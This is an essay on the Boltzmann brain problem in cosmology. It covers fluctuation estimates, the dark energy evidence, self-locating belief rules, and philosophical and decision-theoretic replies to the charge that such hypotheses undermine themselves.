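# Boltzmann brains, simulations and self-refuting hypotheses

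## How physics could imply that you are a Boltzmann brain

A Boltzmann brain is a conscious observer that forms when randomly moving matter happens to fall into the right arrangement. Its memories record nothing real, because the same accident that produced the brain produced them too. An ordinary observer evolved in an orderly world and mostly remembers things that happened. Physicists and philosophers care about Boltzmann brains because some respectable theories of the universe predict that they vastly outnumber ordinary observers, and anyone who accepts such a theory has to ask which kind of observer they are.

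Other hypotheses raise the same difficulty. Someone convinced that they live in a simulation too crude to give them true evidence must also question the evidence that convinced them. A hypothesis is self-undermining if believing it removes the reasons for believing it. Such a hypothesis may still be true, which is why people disagree about how to respond to it. The Boltzmann case is a good first example because it starts from ordinary physics.

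### Why small fluctuations win

In the late nineteenth century Ludwig Boltzmann used probability to explain the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that entropy (roughly, disorder) increases. The particles of a gas have far more disorderly arrangements than orderly ones, so a gas left to itself almost always becomes more disordered. Given enough time, though, it will return to order by chance. In 1896 Boltzmann published a suggestion, which he credited to his assistant, Ignaz Schütz, that the universe as a whole might be dead and uniform, and that everything we see might be a patch that became orderly by chance.

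Arthur Eddington found the flaw in 1931. The probability of a fluctuation shrinks exponentially with the drop in entropy it requires, P ∝ e^(−ΔS). A fluctuation that produces one galaxy is extremely rare, and one that produces a whole sky of galaxies is exponentially rarer. If the order around us arose by chance, we should therefore expect to find only as much of it as our existence as observers requires. Richard Feynman taught first-year students that, on this hypothesis, any part of the world nobody has looked at before should be disordered, but we find order there too. Later physicists concluded that the most likely fluctuation containing an observer has no planet or body, only as much brain as thinking requires.

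Brains evolved on Earth, but only because the early universe was extraordinarily orderly and life on Earth still depends on that order. Starting from equilibrium, chance would first have to produce a biosphere, and the physicist Sean Carroll points out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that this is enormously less likely than producing a lone brain. The brain also doesn't need surroundings that match its contents. If a photograph of a birthday party fluctuates into existence, no party need have taken place, and the same is true of a memory of the party.

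### How long is long enough

To estimate the rate, Carroll assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, each with a mass of about 10^9 electronvolts. He also assumes that the thermal bath has a temperature of about 10^−33 electronvolts (about 10^−29 degrees above absolute zero), the standard cosmological model's value for the far future. The decrease in entropy needed to form the brain is its mass divided by the temperature, or roughly 10^66. Brains then appear at a rate of about e^(−10^66), which is so small that it makes no difference whether the rate is per second or per billion years.

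He then compares two imaginary universes, each about the size of the one we can observe. Universe A lasts 10^18 seconds, on the order of our universe's present age, and Universe B lasts e^(10^122) seconds. Both contain the same number of ordinary observers, between 10^11 (the number of people who have ever lived on Earth) and a deliberately high 10^124. Universe A has essentially no Boltzmann brains, while Universe B has about e^(10^122) of them, because subtracting 10^66 from an exponent of 10^122 barely changes it.

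So the argument depends on whether brains fluctuate into existence at all and whether the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10^66) years. It hardly matters how much brain a thought requires or how many aliens there are.

The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, seems to meet both conditions. Λ (lambda) stands for the cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space expands, and CDM stands for cold dark matter. The constant makes the expansion accelerate forever, so distant galaxies move out of view, matter thins out, and space approaches a featureless condition called de Sitter space.

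In the 1970s Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that, because of quantum mechanics, such a space never cools to absolute zero. Its horizon, the distance beyond which no signal can ever reach us, gives off a faint heat, much as a black hole does. Empty space therefore remains a thermal bath for as long as it lasts, which is close to what Boltzmann imagined. This follows from the model that cosmologists fitted to observations and doesn't require a multiverse.

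### Whether the prediction holds

Physicists disagree about whether empty de Sitter space fluctuates just because it is warm. Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack have argued that its quantum state is stationary, meaning that the state does not change over time. A particle detector placed in this space would register particles, but the vacuum contains no detector, and in their view nothing happens without one that could assemble a brain.

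This depends on what it means for something to happen in quantum mechanics. Seth Lloyd uses a more permissive criterion, under which Boltzmann brains appear in almost any cosmology, even one without dark energy. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind had earlier raised another problem. If there are only finitely many independent quantum states inside the horizon, and nothing exists beyond it to carry disturbances away, the universe can never settle permanently into its vacuum, and fluctuations of every kind recur. Carroll, who has a stake in the first position, calls the issue "murky".

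The vacuum might also decay into one of lower energy before any brains have time to form. That works only if the decay is fast, with roughly one bubble of new vacuum per observable universe within something like its present age. Slower than that, and the space between the bubbles grows faster than the bubbles can fill it. (Carroll puts the chance of such a bubble reaching the Earth in a given century at one in a hundred million.)

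Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) show in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the second law share the same assumption about how entropy evolves at random. They differ only in which moment they take as given, and that choice is arbitrary in both cases. The paper concludes that neither is more legitimate than the other in that respect, which makes it harder to dismiss the Boltzmann brain hypothesis as a misuse of thermodynamics.

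The prediction also needs dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, to stay constant or at least settle at a positive value. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey run from a telescope in Arizona, found hints that dark energy is weakening. Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, put the strength of this evidence at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other data are included. Three sigma corresponds to a 0.3% chance of a fluke, and physicists want five before they announce a discovery.

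Better supernova data have since brought the top figure down to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma, according to Lahav and Shah (2026) in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*. They add that 3.2 sigma corresponds to Bayesian odds of only about five to one, and their verdict, borrowed from Scottish law, is "Not Proven". *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, an analysis from November 2026 that leaves out the afterglow of the Big Bang, finds a preference of 2.4 sigma. Cosmologists remain split. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by the DESI result and George Efstathiou as even more confident that the team has misinterpreted it. The first dark-energy results from DESI's full five-year survey should arrive in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*.

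A firm detection of evolving dark energy would weaken the case for Boltzmann brains but would not rule them out. In the evolving model that Lahav and Shah plot, the universe still expands forever, but in about six billion years matter dominates again and the expansion rate falls towards zero. The horizon's temperature would fall with it, and on the usual picture this would get rid of the Boltzmann brains. But that curve is a two-parameter fit to the past, extended into the future. Dark energy could instead weaken for a while and then level off at some small positive value, and no survey of the last thirteen billion years can rule that out for the next 10^(10^66) years. The argument that follows requires only that an eternal warm universe deserves a fair share of anyone's credence.

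### From the universe to you

In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) follows the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci in dividing the argument into two steps. First, ordinary scientific evidence makes it reasonable to give significant credence to the hypothesis that Boltzmann brains dominate the universe. This means that of all the observers, at all times, that you might be given your evidence, the vast majority are Boltzmann brains. Second, if Boltzmann brains do dominate, you should be confident that you are one of them. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 30% chance therefore ends up close to 30% confident of being a Boltzmann brain.

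The second step concerns self-locating belief, which is belief about which observer in the world you are, rather than what the world is like. It relies on an indifference principle, the rule that you should divide your credence equally among the observers you might be, given your evidence.

In a simple example, someone secretly tosses a fair coin and creates one observer in room 1 if it lands heads, or a hundred observers, one in each of rooms 1 to 100, if it lands tails. The rooms are all alike inside, and you wake up in one of them. Under the indifference principle, your credence that you are in any particular room, given tails, should be one hundredth. The principle doesn't determine how likely tails is, and two further rules give different answers to that question.

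Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers that exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. An observer wakes up whichever way the coin falls, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also favours worlds in proportion to the number of observers in them that you might be. Tails has a hundred times as many as heads, so its probability is 100/101. Now you open the door and read the number 1. Under SSA, the probability of reading 1 was 1 given heads and 1/100 given tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. Under SIA, the larger number of observers given tails exactly offsets the lower chance of reading 1, so the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

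Philosophers have resisted the argument at both steps. Some doubt that a thing with no evolutionary past could be conscious, though that reply has trouble with larger fluctuations, in which whole miniature worlds form by chance and last a while. Others, following Timothy Williamson, hold that a person's evidence rules out being a Boltzmann brain because it includes real interactions with tables and telephones, which a Boltzmann brain has never had. Still others reject the indifference principle. Elga thinks one of these replies may well be right, but sets them aside to examine what follows if none is.

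### Two complaints that are easy to confuse

People who agree that Boltzmann brains count against a theory often disagree about why. One objection is that the theory predicts chaos, but we see order. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection in *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*. Most brains formed by chance would have jumbled experiences. Even among the few that see orderly shapes on the left of their visual field, nearly all would see noise on the right. If most observers were like that, seeing a page of legible text would be extraordinarily unlikely, so seeing one is overwhelming evidence against the theory. The theory also implies that your experience will almost certainly dissolve in the next moment, which doesn't happen.

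That reasoning needs a rule that lets you treat which observer you are as evidence. In the earlier *Forcing Anthropics* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a coin flip that puts either a billion copies of you in green rooms and one in a red room, or a billion in red rooms and one in a green room. You wake up in a red room. If you refuse to update because somebody was bound to wake up in a red room either way, then you should also refuse to update on your orderly experience, since somebody in a big enough chaos was bound to have that too. Yudkowsky disliked this result, but he also announced that his next post would argue against updating.

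Under SSA, your experience is surprising in a crowded universe, provided the reference class includes observers whose experience is nothing like yours. SIA cancels that surprise by favouring the crowded universe in the first place. Both have awkward consequences elsewhere. Under SIA, a philosopher could become nearly certain of whichever of two theories predicts more observers, before anyone had made an observation. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki object to SSA with a wide reference class using the example of Jupiter. If there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures float in its atmosphere, and your reference class includes them, then without anyone having looked, the fact that you are human pushes that chance below one per cent.

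Carroll adopts Radford Neal's remedy of counting only the observers who have exactly your data. This excludes the Jovians and all the brains with jumbled experiences, so the complaint from order no longer applies. A different complaint remains, because some Boltzmann brains share your exact experience, and its order cannot distinguish you from them.

Carroll makes this point through a conversation between two scientists. The calm one says that she has arms and legs and is sitting in an office. The worried one answers that offices fluctuate into existence too, and that nearly all the observers in such offices arose that way. The calm one points her telescope at the microwave background, waits a second, and looks again. It is still there, which it would not be if it were a random fluctuation. But her evidence is now a memory of having waited and looked, and in a universe of this kind nearly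 everyone with that memory is also a fluctuation.

The argument works even if only a tiny fraction of Boltzmann brains duplicate your experience. If just one in e^(10^100) has exactly your experience, Universe B still contains about e^(10^122) that do, while a region the size of our observable universe is unlikely to contain more than one ordinary observer who does. Further observation doesn't help, because whatever you see, more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers will see the same thing.

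The duplicates also have the same memories as you, including the memory of learning that the universe is expanding and that its horizon is warm. A duplicate has those beliefs by accident. If you are probably a duplicate, then you probably have them by accident too, and you no longer have reason to trust the physics that led you to that conclusion. Carroll calls a theory with this defect cognitively unstable.

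## The argument that these hypotheses refute themselves

Some people turn this loss of trust into an argument against the hypothesis that caused it. A short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, does so with the example of dark energy. Suppose our best model of dark energy implies that the far future will contain an enormous number of Boltzmann brains, and you conclude that you are one of them. Everything you thought you knew about dark energy is then noise, including whatever made you accept the model. Written out in full, the reasoning has five steps:

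1. Some evidence, E, supports a theory, T.
2. If T is true, I am probably a Boltzmann brain, or I live in a degraded simulation (one too coarse, brief or patched for its inhabitants' evidence to show how any world works).
3. If I am in either position, E has nothing to do with whether T is true.
4. So by accepting T, I lose my reason for accepting it.
5. So I should set T aside.

The argument relies most on step 3. A Boltzmann brain's memory of reading about distant supernovae is no better evidence than the birthday photograph that formed by chance. Being a Boltzmann brain would suggest that something like T is true, because only some universes produce such brains, but you couldn't learn this from E.

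The post's author thinks that the idea of living in an ancestor simulation, a computer reconstruction of the simulators' own past, fails in a similar way. The case is vaguer, since it depends on what future societies will want to simulate, and it has an exception. If civilisations run almost nothing but ancestor simulations, then the evidence of simulated people resembles the simulators' own history, and they can learn something from it about the world outside. (Nick Bostrom, who published the simulation argument in 2003, denies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that it undermines itself.)

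A commenter on the post was reminded of Karl Popper's objection to determinism, that if everything is fixed in advance, there is no point in arguing for anything, including determinism. The comparison makes the self-refutation argument look weaker than it is. A deterministic system can still give correct answers, as a pocket calculator does, whereas nothing connects a Boltzmann brain's beliefs with the facts.

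### Undermining without contradiction

Suppose you find a notebook containing the sentence "A machine wrote everything in this notebook by choosing words at random." If the sentence is true, the notebook gives you no reason to believe it. It could still be true, since a random machine will occasionally produce a true sentence. By contrast, the sentence "There are no sentences in this notebook" would be false in any notebook that contained it, and you could tell that without knowing where the notebook came from.

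Theories that predict Boltzmann brains are like the first notebook. Carroll's Universe B, which lasts long enough to fill up with Boltzmann brains, involves no contradiction. Early in its history it contains ordinary astronomers with working telescopes, who measure the expansion of space and correctly infer what kind of universe they live in. If one of them sets the theory aside because of the five-step argument, she gives up a true belief she had reached by a sound method.

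So step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. Once you set T aside, you no longer have any special reason to distrust your memories, so E counts as evidence again, and it supports T. Steps 1 to 4 then apply again, and you need a further premise to break the cycle.

One candidate is that nobody should give any credence to a theory that nobody could have good reason to believe. Carroll does roughly this by giving such theories a prior probability of zero. The philosopher John Pittard objects that if your evidence seems to favour such a theory, you have reason to worry about the evidence. Goldstein, Struyve and Tumulka offer another candidate in *A Brain Puzzle for Modern Cosmology*. They hold that we have more reason to trust our memories than to trust any physical theory, so we should reject a theory that conflicts with our memories.

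*Boltzmann Brains, Evil Demons, and Why It's Occasionally a Good Idea* (2017), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, raises a difficulty for all such premises. You can doubt your own reasoning in any universe, with or without Boltzmann brains, as Descartes did when he imagined a demon deceiving him. So you need some general argument for trusting reason, whatever cosmologists find. If you have one, it presumably justifies trusting your reasoning in Universe B too, so you no longer need to reject T.

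### What the LessWrong post does instead

The post's author doesn't rely on step 5. The author lists three possibilities: no Boltzmann brains ever form, they form and I am not one, or they form and I am one. All three fit what we observe, so the choice between them depends on how likely each was to begin with and on which rule we use for self-locating belief. The author tries three rules and gets three different answers.

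The self-indication assumption favours worlds with more observers, so it makes the third possibility by far the most likely. The self-sampling assumption, combined with a preference for simple theories, at first slightly favours the universe with Boltzmann brains, because a universe without them needs an extra law to prevent them from forming. But the order in your experience then makes the first possibility overwhelmingly more likely.

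The remaining rule measures how many bits of information it takes to describe the universe and then to describe your place in it, and prefers the smallest total. This favours the second possibility. The universe with Boltzmann brains is the simpler one to describe, and an ordinary observer is much easier to locate within it than a Boltzmann brain. Just over 33 bits will pick out one year from the first ten billion. Picking out a typical year from the first 10^(10^66) takes more than 3 × 10^66 bits, and on the usual way of turning description lengths into probabilities each extra bit halves the probability. (There are also vastly more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers, so the result could depend on whether you compare single observers or add up whole groups.)

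A second commenter pointed out that this reverses a familiar argument. People who doubt that humanity will have a vast number of descendants often say that living at the very beginning of history would make us a tiny and special minority, so singling us out would take more information. By the post's count, it takes less. That count seems better if information means length of description, since "page 2" is a shorter address than "page 48,317". But the familiar argument is about how rare early people are, and a short address doesn't make them less rare. Another reader rejected the choice between the three situations, arguing that you exist in all of them at once, to the extent that each is possible.

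None of the three rules leads us to reject T on the grounds that it refutes itself. Two of them let us keep T. The self-sampling assumption does lead us to reject it, but only because our experience is orderly, which is the first of the two complaints described earlier.

### Trusting the records in order to reject them

Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, calls the hypothesis "self-defeating". He credits the philosopher Wayne Myrvold with what should be "the first and, quite possibly, the last response" to it. If we are Boltzmann brains, every experiment in the history of science is a false memory, including those that taught us how heat and gases behave. Norton adds that we might also be deluded for a moment into finding the reasoning convincing. This goes further than step 3, since we would lose the inference from E to T as well as E itself.

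He nevertheless goes on to attack the physics. One argument that brains will form uses Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which guarantees that a gas in a sealed box will eventually return arbitrarily close to any state it has been in. The theorem requires a finite space of possible states, and the universe may not have one. Even if the theorem applied, recurrence would only bring back things that have existed. The brains that have existed evolved on planets, so recurrence would bring back the planets too. To get a lone brain, you have to assume that a lone brain is possible, which is what the argument was meant to show.

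The other way is to imagine a brain decaying into equilibrium and then run the process backwards. But the weak nuclear force, which causes some radioactive decay, doesn't behave the same way in both directions of time. A reversed brain would also grow younger and lose its memories. For it to become a Boltzmann brain with experiences like ours, the process would have to stop and change direction at just the right moment, and the reversibility of physics doesn't guarantee that it can.

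Norton also doubts that chance would produce brains like ours. You remember the sun rising on each of the last 365 days. A brain with random memories could remember it rising on some days and not on others, in 2^365 combinations (about 10^110), of which only one matches yours. He calls brains with any of the other combinations "batty brains". One objection is that a brain doesn't need orderly memories as long as it believes for a moment that it has them. Norton answers that beliefs about one's memories can vary in just as many ways, and that if even our sense of what is convincing is an accident, the hypothesis is even more self-defeating. He admits that he isn't sure how much the batty brains argument proves, and it doesn't rule out the exact duplicates that worry Carroll.

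Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, state the self-undermining charge more formally. They write D for all the data we have now, including records and memories, L for the laws of physics, and B for the claim that you are a Boltzmann brain. They accept that D and L together make B very probable, but argue that we cannot infer L from D alone, because a law relates the state of things at one time to their state at another and D covers only a single moment. We also need to know how things were in the past, for example how somebody set up an experiment before reading the result, and we know this only if our records are reliable, an assumption they call R.

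You can then either assume R or not:

- If you assume R, you get the laws, but you must reject B. Reliable records require entropy to have been rising up to now, and on the Boltzmann brain hypothesis it has been falling.
- If you don't assume R, you have no grounds for believing the laws, and B doesn't follow from D alone.

They compare this to a murder trial. Security footage shows Bob in John's house when John is shot, Bob has a motive, and his fingerprints are on the gun. A second tape shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and shooting John. A jury that sees only the first tape will convict an innocent man. Someone who keeps the laws of physics but rejects the records that support them is also reasoning from only part of the evidence.

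The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. R means that your records are reliable and B means that they aren't, so anyone who assumes R has ruled out B before looking at any evidence. The second half is stronger, because it shows that the argument for B relies on the records that B says are unreliable. Someone might reply that the laws don't depend on whether we have grounds for believing them. Rovelli and Wolpert answer that the probability you should give B depends on what you have reason to rely on, and you rely on the laws only because you rely on the records.

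They also supply a premise for step 5. We trust the second law because of our records, and we trust our records because of the second law. They concede that this is circular, but accept it as long as the whole picture is coherent and makes good predictions. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis undermines that picture without offering a replacement, so they treat it like the elves who hide too well for anyone to find, as something possible that nobody has any reason to think likely.

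This is an argument against being a Boltzmann brain, not against a universe that contains them. The cosmology of the previous section is coherent. The universe starts out orderly, ordinary observers keep accurate records, and the brains come much later. Someone persuaded by Rovelli and Wolpert could keep T and give up step 2, believing in such a universe but denying that they are one of its brains.

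The same authors are more cautious in their later paper with Jordan Scharnhorst. They hold that the charge of unstable reasoning defeats only one argument for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and proves nothing about the hypothesis itself. A circular argument doesn't establish its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. They take no side on whether we are Boltzmann brains, because they think physics can't determine which moment to take as given.

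They also discuss a variant, the "1000 CE hypothesis", which moves the special moment of low entropy from the present to the year 1000. On this view our records of the Roman Empire are an accident, but those of the last thousand years are sound. By Eddington's reasoning this would be a far rarer fluctuation than a lone brain. But nearly all the experimental evidence for modern physics dates from after 1000, so steps 3 and 4 barely apply. The hypothesis may have other faults, but it doesn't destroy the evidence for physics.

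### What to do if you might be a Boltzmann brain

You may never settle what to believe about these hypotheses, but you still have to decide what to do. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, has worked out what different decision theories recommend. He starts by asking whether you have a duty to be happy, given that brains with your exact state of mind may exist elsewhere and would be happy too.

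Jordan Arel takes a view of this kind in *Momentism* (2025), arguing that a Boltzmann brain has no time to accomplish anything, so it may as well enjoy the moment, and that in choosing to enjoy it you could be deciding for an infinite number of others. Armstrong considers this a mistake, at least for brains that last only an instant, because some of them are happy and some are sad regardless of your mood. Your mood only changes which of them match you.

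He compares it to a puzzle about blackmail. A perfect predictor sends you a letter saying that you have termites if and only if you won't pay £1,000, and sends it only when that is true. Paying doesn't get rid of termites. But if you are the sort of person who pays, you get the letter only when you have no termites, and if you aren't, you get it only when you do.

A choice can matter to a Boltzmann brain only if the brain lasts long enough to feel the result, which Armstrong puts at a second or more, and only if its decisions actually cause what it feels next. For brains that last up to about ten seconds, he suggests that someone who cares about the effects of their own actions should choose the action a with the highest value of

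P_B·H_B(a) + (1 − P_B)(U(a) + H(a)).

P_B is the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain right now, and H_B(a) is the happiness a gives you if you are one. If you are an ordinary observer, U(a) is the good a does in the world and H(a) is the happiness it gives you. The formula has no term for good that a Boltzmann brain does in the world, because the brain won't do any in ten seconds.

Suppose you can either work or relax. If you are an ordinary observer, working is worth 10 in total and relaxing is worth 4. If you are a Boltzmann brain, working is worth nothing and relaxing gives you a brief pleasure worth 0.001.

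| Probability of being a Boltzmann brain | Value of working | Value of relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 |

Working is the better choice in the first case and relaxing in the second. Relaxing becomes better only when you think you are more than 6,000 times as likely to be a Boltzmann brain as not, so even someone nearly certain of being one should usually carry on as normal. But the estimate of 0.9999 in the second case came from physics, and if it is correct, you almost certainly believe that physics by accident. The formula takes P_B as given, so it can't be used to check whether your estimate is justified.

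Armstrong prefers functional decision theory, in which you choose as if you were settling the output of every mind that reasons the way you do. Suppose you also care about everyone's happiness and simply add it up. For short-lived brains, the value of an action is then

U(a) + H(a) + Σ P(b)·H_b(a_b),

where the sum covers every Boltzmann brain b that would do a if and only if you would. P(b) is the probability that b exists, not the probability that you are b. H_b(a_b) is how happy b becomes by doing it.

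The formula no longer contains P_B, so even if you are certain that you are an ordinary observer, the total gain to Boltzmann brains can outweigh your loss. In the example, relaxing makes you worse off by 6 and each brain better off by 0.001, so you should relax if you expect more than 6,000 brains to choose as you do. The self-undermining argument doesn't change this, because an ordinary observer can trust the physics that predicts the brains.

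The brains' short lives might protect you. Armstrong thinks that brains produced by quantum fluctuations generally don't last long enough to carry out a decision, and he suspects, with less confidence, that their choices don't cause what happens to them next. A different process could produce long-lasting simulations containing many such minds, but he considers it far less probable. Even if the brains did count, you could help them only while thinking about them, because only then are they making the same decision as you. You would have a reason to cheer up while reading this paragraph, but resolving to be a more cheerful person in general would do nothing for them.

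The pseudonymous PlatypusNinja proposes a simpler rule in *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* (2010), which is to ignore any possibility in which your actions make no difference to what you care about. In the post's example, you are on a runaway train heading for a cliff, with one button marked "eject" and another marked "self-destruct painfully". A being who is never wrong tells you there is a 50% chance that both buttons are fake. You press "eject", and you would also press it if the chance were 99% or if nobody could tell you the chance.

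Armstrong's first formula shows why this works. If H_B(a) is the same for every action, the Boltzmann brain term adds the same amount to each, so the best action for an ordinary observer is the best overall whenever P_B is below 1. You can therefore choose an action without deciding whether T refutes itself or how likely it is. This doesn't give you a reason to stop believing T, and PlatypusNinja concedes that the news about the buttons might make you sad.

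The rule no longer holds if your choice makes even a small difference in the possibility you were ignoring. Suppose the eject button burns your hand whether or not it works, and escaping is worth 50 times as much to you as avoiding the burn. If there is a 50% chance that the buttons are fake, you should still press it, but at 99% the expected benefit is only half the harm from the burn, so you shouldn't. To apply the rule to Boltzmann brains, you have to assume that they fall apart before any choice can make them better or worse off.

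## Carroll's cognitive instability and the Bayesian replies

Carroll takes the phrase "cognitively unstable" from the philosopher David Albert. His argument from cognitive instability replaces a simpler one: in a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains you would probably be one, you aren't one, so you don't live in such a universe. Carroll thinks this is nearly right, but as his conversation between the two scientists showed, no observation can establish that you aren't a random fluctuation. He therefore objects that these theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", not that the data rule them out.

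Carroll's remedy is to give every cosmology dominated by Boltzmann brains a prior of zero, or very close to it. A prior is the credence a theory deserves before the evidence. Bayesians multiply it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true, so a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever anyone observes. Carroll admits that a cosmology of this kind might be true, but he sees no reason to be confident of it if it would leave us with no right to be confident of anything.

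The five-step argument of the previous section starts from the same loss of trust but reaches a weaker conclusion. It removes the evidence's support for a theory, which at most returns the theory to its prior. Carroll takes away the prior as well, so the theory can't recover once we start trusting our memories again.

Carroll also rejects a universe full of Boltzmann brains, whereas Rovelli and Wolpert's version lets you keep that universe and deny only that you are one of them. Hartle and Srednicki formalize this by treating a cosmology as a description of the universe plus a set of probabilities for which observer in it you are. You may then assign all the probability to ordinary observers. Carroll calls this "cheating". You can't check from the inside whether your memories are accurate, so you would be choosing the answer because you like it. There is also no clear line between observers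 who are deceived and those who are merely mistaken. In a fluctuating universe, some observers would be fooled only until the microwave background vanished from their telescopes.

Unlike simply denying that you are a Boltzmann brain, Carroll's rule can require a change in physics. If the standard model of cosmology does predict mostly Boltzmann brains, cosmologists must change it or find a better one, even if it fits every measurement they have made.

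### Trouble with a prior of zero

In *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, Maggiani takes up Matthew Kotzen's objection that a theory can be unstable without being improbable. Imagine that a group controls all the evidence you ever see, including any evidence about the group. You could never have good evidence for this hypothesis, but if it explained your experience well enough, it might still deserve more than negligible credence.

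Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, a draft of his later paper, worries about how far the rule would extend. If it covers Boltzmann brains, it should also cover worlds with huge numbers of deceived simulated minds, and we might be able to create such minds. Suppose we build sensors that will trigger their creation only if a nuclear war starts. If worlds containing many such minds have a prior of zero, we can be sure that either something will always stop the sensors from working, however carefully engineers build them, or there will never be a nuclear war. It would be very strange to learn either of these from a rule about priors.

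Carroll could instead give a prior of zero to every world in which such minds might arise, but that would rule out worlds where nobody creates them and nobody is deceived. He could also point out that he is concerned with observers who have data just like ours, which most simulated minds wouldn't have. That narrows the problem, but a determined engineer could give simulated minds our data. Elga himself calls the worry "far from decisive".

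### What ordinary updating does

In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), the physicist Don Page accepts that these theories are cognitively unstable but argues that conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them, without a special rule. A model with invented numbers shows how that could work and what it depends on.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with a prior of 1/2. The small world, S, contains N ordinary observers and no Boltzmann brains. The large world, L, contains N ordinary observers and 10^12·N Boltzmann brains. Your evidence, E, is everything you seem to see and remember, including the cosmological data. The chance of having E is 0.1 for an observer in S, 0.9 for an ordinary observer in L and 10^−9 for a Boltzmann brain. The last figure is tiny because a Boltzmann brain could be having any jumble of experiences. A cosmologist who ignored Boltzmann brains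 would say that E favours L by nine to one.

We start with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), taking all observers as the reference class. Nearly everyone in L is a Boltzmann brain, so the probability of E given L is about 10^−9, compared with 0.1 given S. E therefore favours S by a hundred million to one, and the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain falls from about 1/2 to about 10^−8.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also favour worlds with more observers. On average, 0.1·N observers in S have E, as do 0.9·N ordinary observers and 1,000·N Boltzmann brains in L. The probability that you are a Boltzmann brain is therefore 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. This confidence comes from the counting rule rather than from E, which lowers it. Without E, the odds that you were a Boltzmann brain were 500 billion to one, and E reduced them to a thousand to one.

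Neal's rule, which Carroll prefers, gives a different answer. It counts only observers with your data, so a world's probability depends only on whether it contains any. If N is large, both worlds almost certainly contain someone with E, so L keeps its probability of 1/2. If L is true, nearly everyone with E is a Boltzmann brain.

| Rule | Probability of being a Boltzmann brain before E | Probability of L given E | Probability of being a Boltzmann brain given E |
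|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting all observers | 0.5 | 10^−8 | 10^−8 |
| SIA | 0.999999999998 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| Neal's rule, with N large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Page's solution works in the top row. Under Neal's rule the evidence does not change the probability of L, which is why Carroll needs a special prior. Under all three rules, if you live in L and have E, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. The rules differ in how probable they make L.

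Neal's rule does worse with realistic evidence, which is much more detailed than E. A small world probably contains nobody with your exact experience, whereas a large enough world certainly does, so the rule begins to favour L. Maggiani points out that SIA and a rule much like Neal's favour L whatever the evidence. A medieval peasant looking at a cloud would have as much reason to believe in Boltzmann brains as a modern cosmologist. He sets both rules aside because the difficulty has little to do with cosmology, which is a fair way to limit a paper but doesn't show that the rules are wrong. Carroll said in his introduction to a podcast conversation with Elga that there is no agreed procedure for these puzzles.

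### Elga's pill bottle

Suppose some rule did make you confident that you were a Boltzmann brain. Carroll would say that you couldn't reasonably stay confident. Elga thinks you could, and illustrates this with a case of unreliable vision.

Suppose you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin. Then you look at the label and seem to read that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. Believing that you took Labelscramble seems unstable, because if you did, you shouldn't trust what you read. Believing that you didn't take it seems unstable too, because you would then have no reason to doubt your eyes and should conclude from the label that you did.

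Elga shows that the answer depends on what you believed before you looked. Let D be the claim that you took Labelscramble, and R the fact that you seem to read its name. He fills in the details in three ways:

1. You were certain that the label was accurate, that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around, and that your eyes would work perfectly unless you had taken it. You could then never seem to read its name without having taken it, so P(R and not D) = 0 and P(D given R) = 1.
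2. You also gave a little credence to many other "fishy" hypotheses, such as a different hallucinogen, a mislabelled bottle or failing eyes. If there are k of them in all, with equal priors and equal chances of producing R, you become confident that something is wrong, but each gets a probability of only about 1/k. With 50 of them, D gets about 2%.
3. You knew that a mislabelled bottle always carries the name of a real drug, whereas Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters. With 26 letters and a space there are about 10^143 such strings, nearly all of them gibberish. Reading a sensible label is therefore almost conclusive evidence that you did not take Labelscramble.

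In the first case you can be certain that you hallucinated the label and still have good reason to believe what it says. You knew in advance that you would see those words only if you had taken the drug, and that knowledge didn't depend on your ability to read labels.

For Boltzmann brains, Elga assumes a rule like SSA, which he acknowledges is not neutral. The third pill case then matches the top row of the table. Orderly experience counts so heavily against being a Boltzmann brain that you should conclude the universe is small, even though the cosmological data seem to show that it is large. Believing that you are an ordinary observer doesn't lead you back to believing the universe is large, so the supposed cycle never starts.

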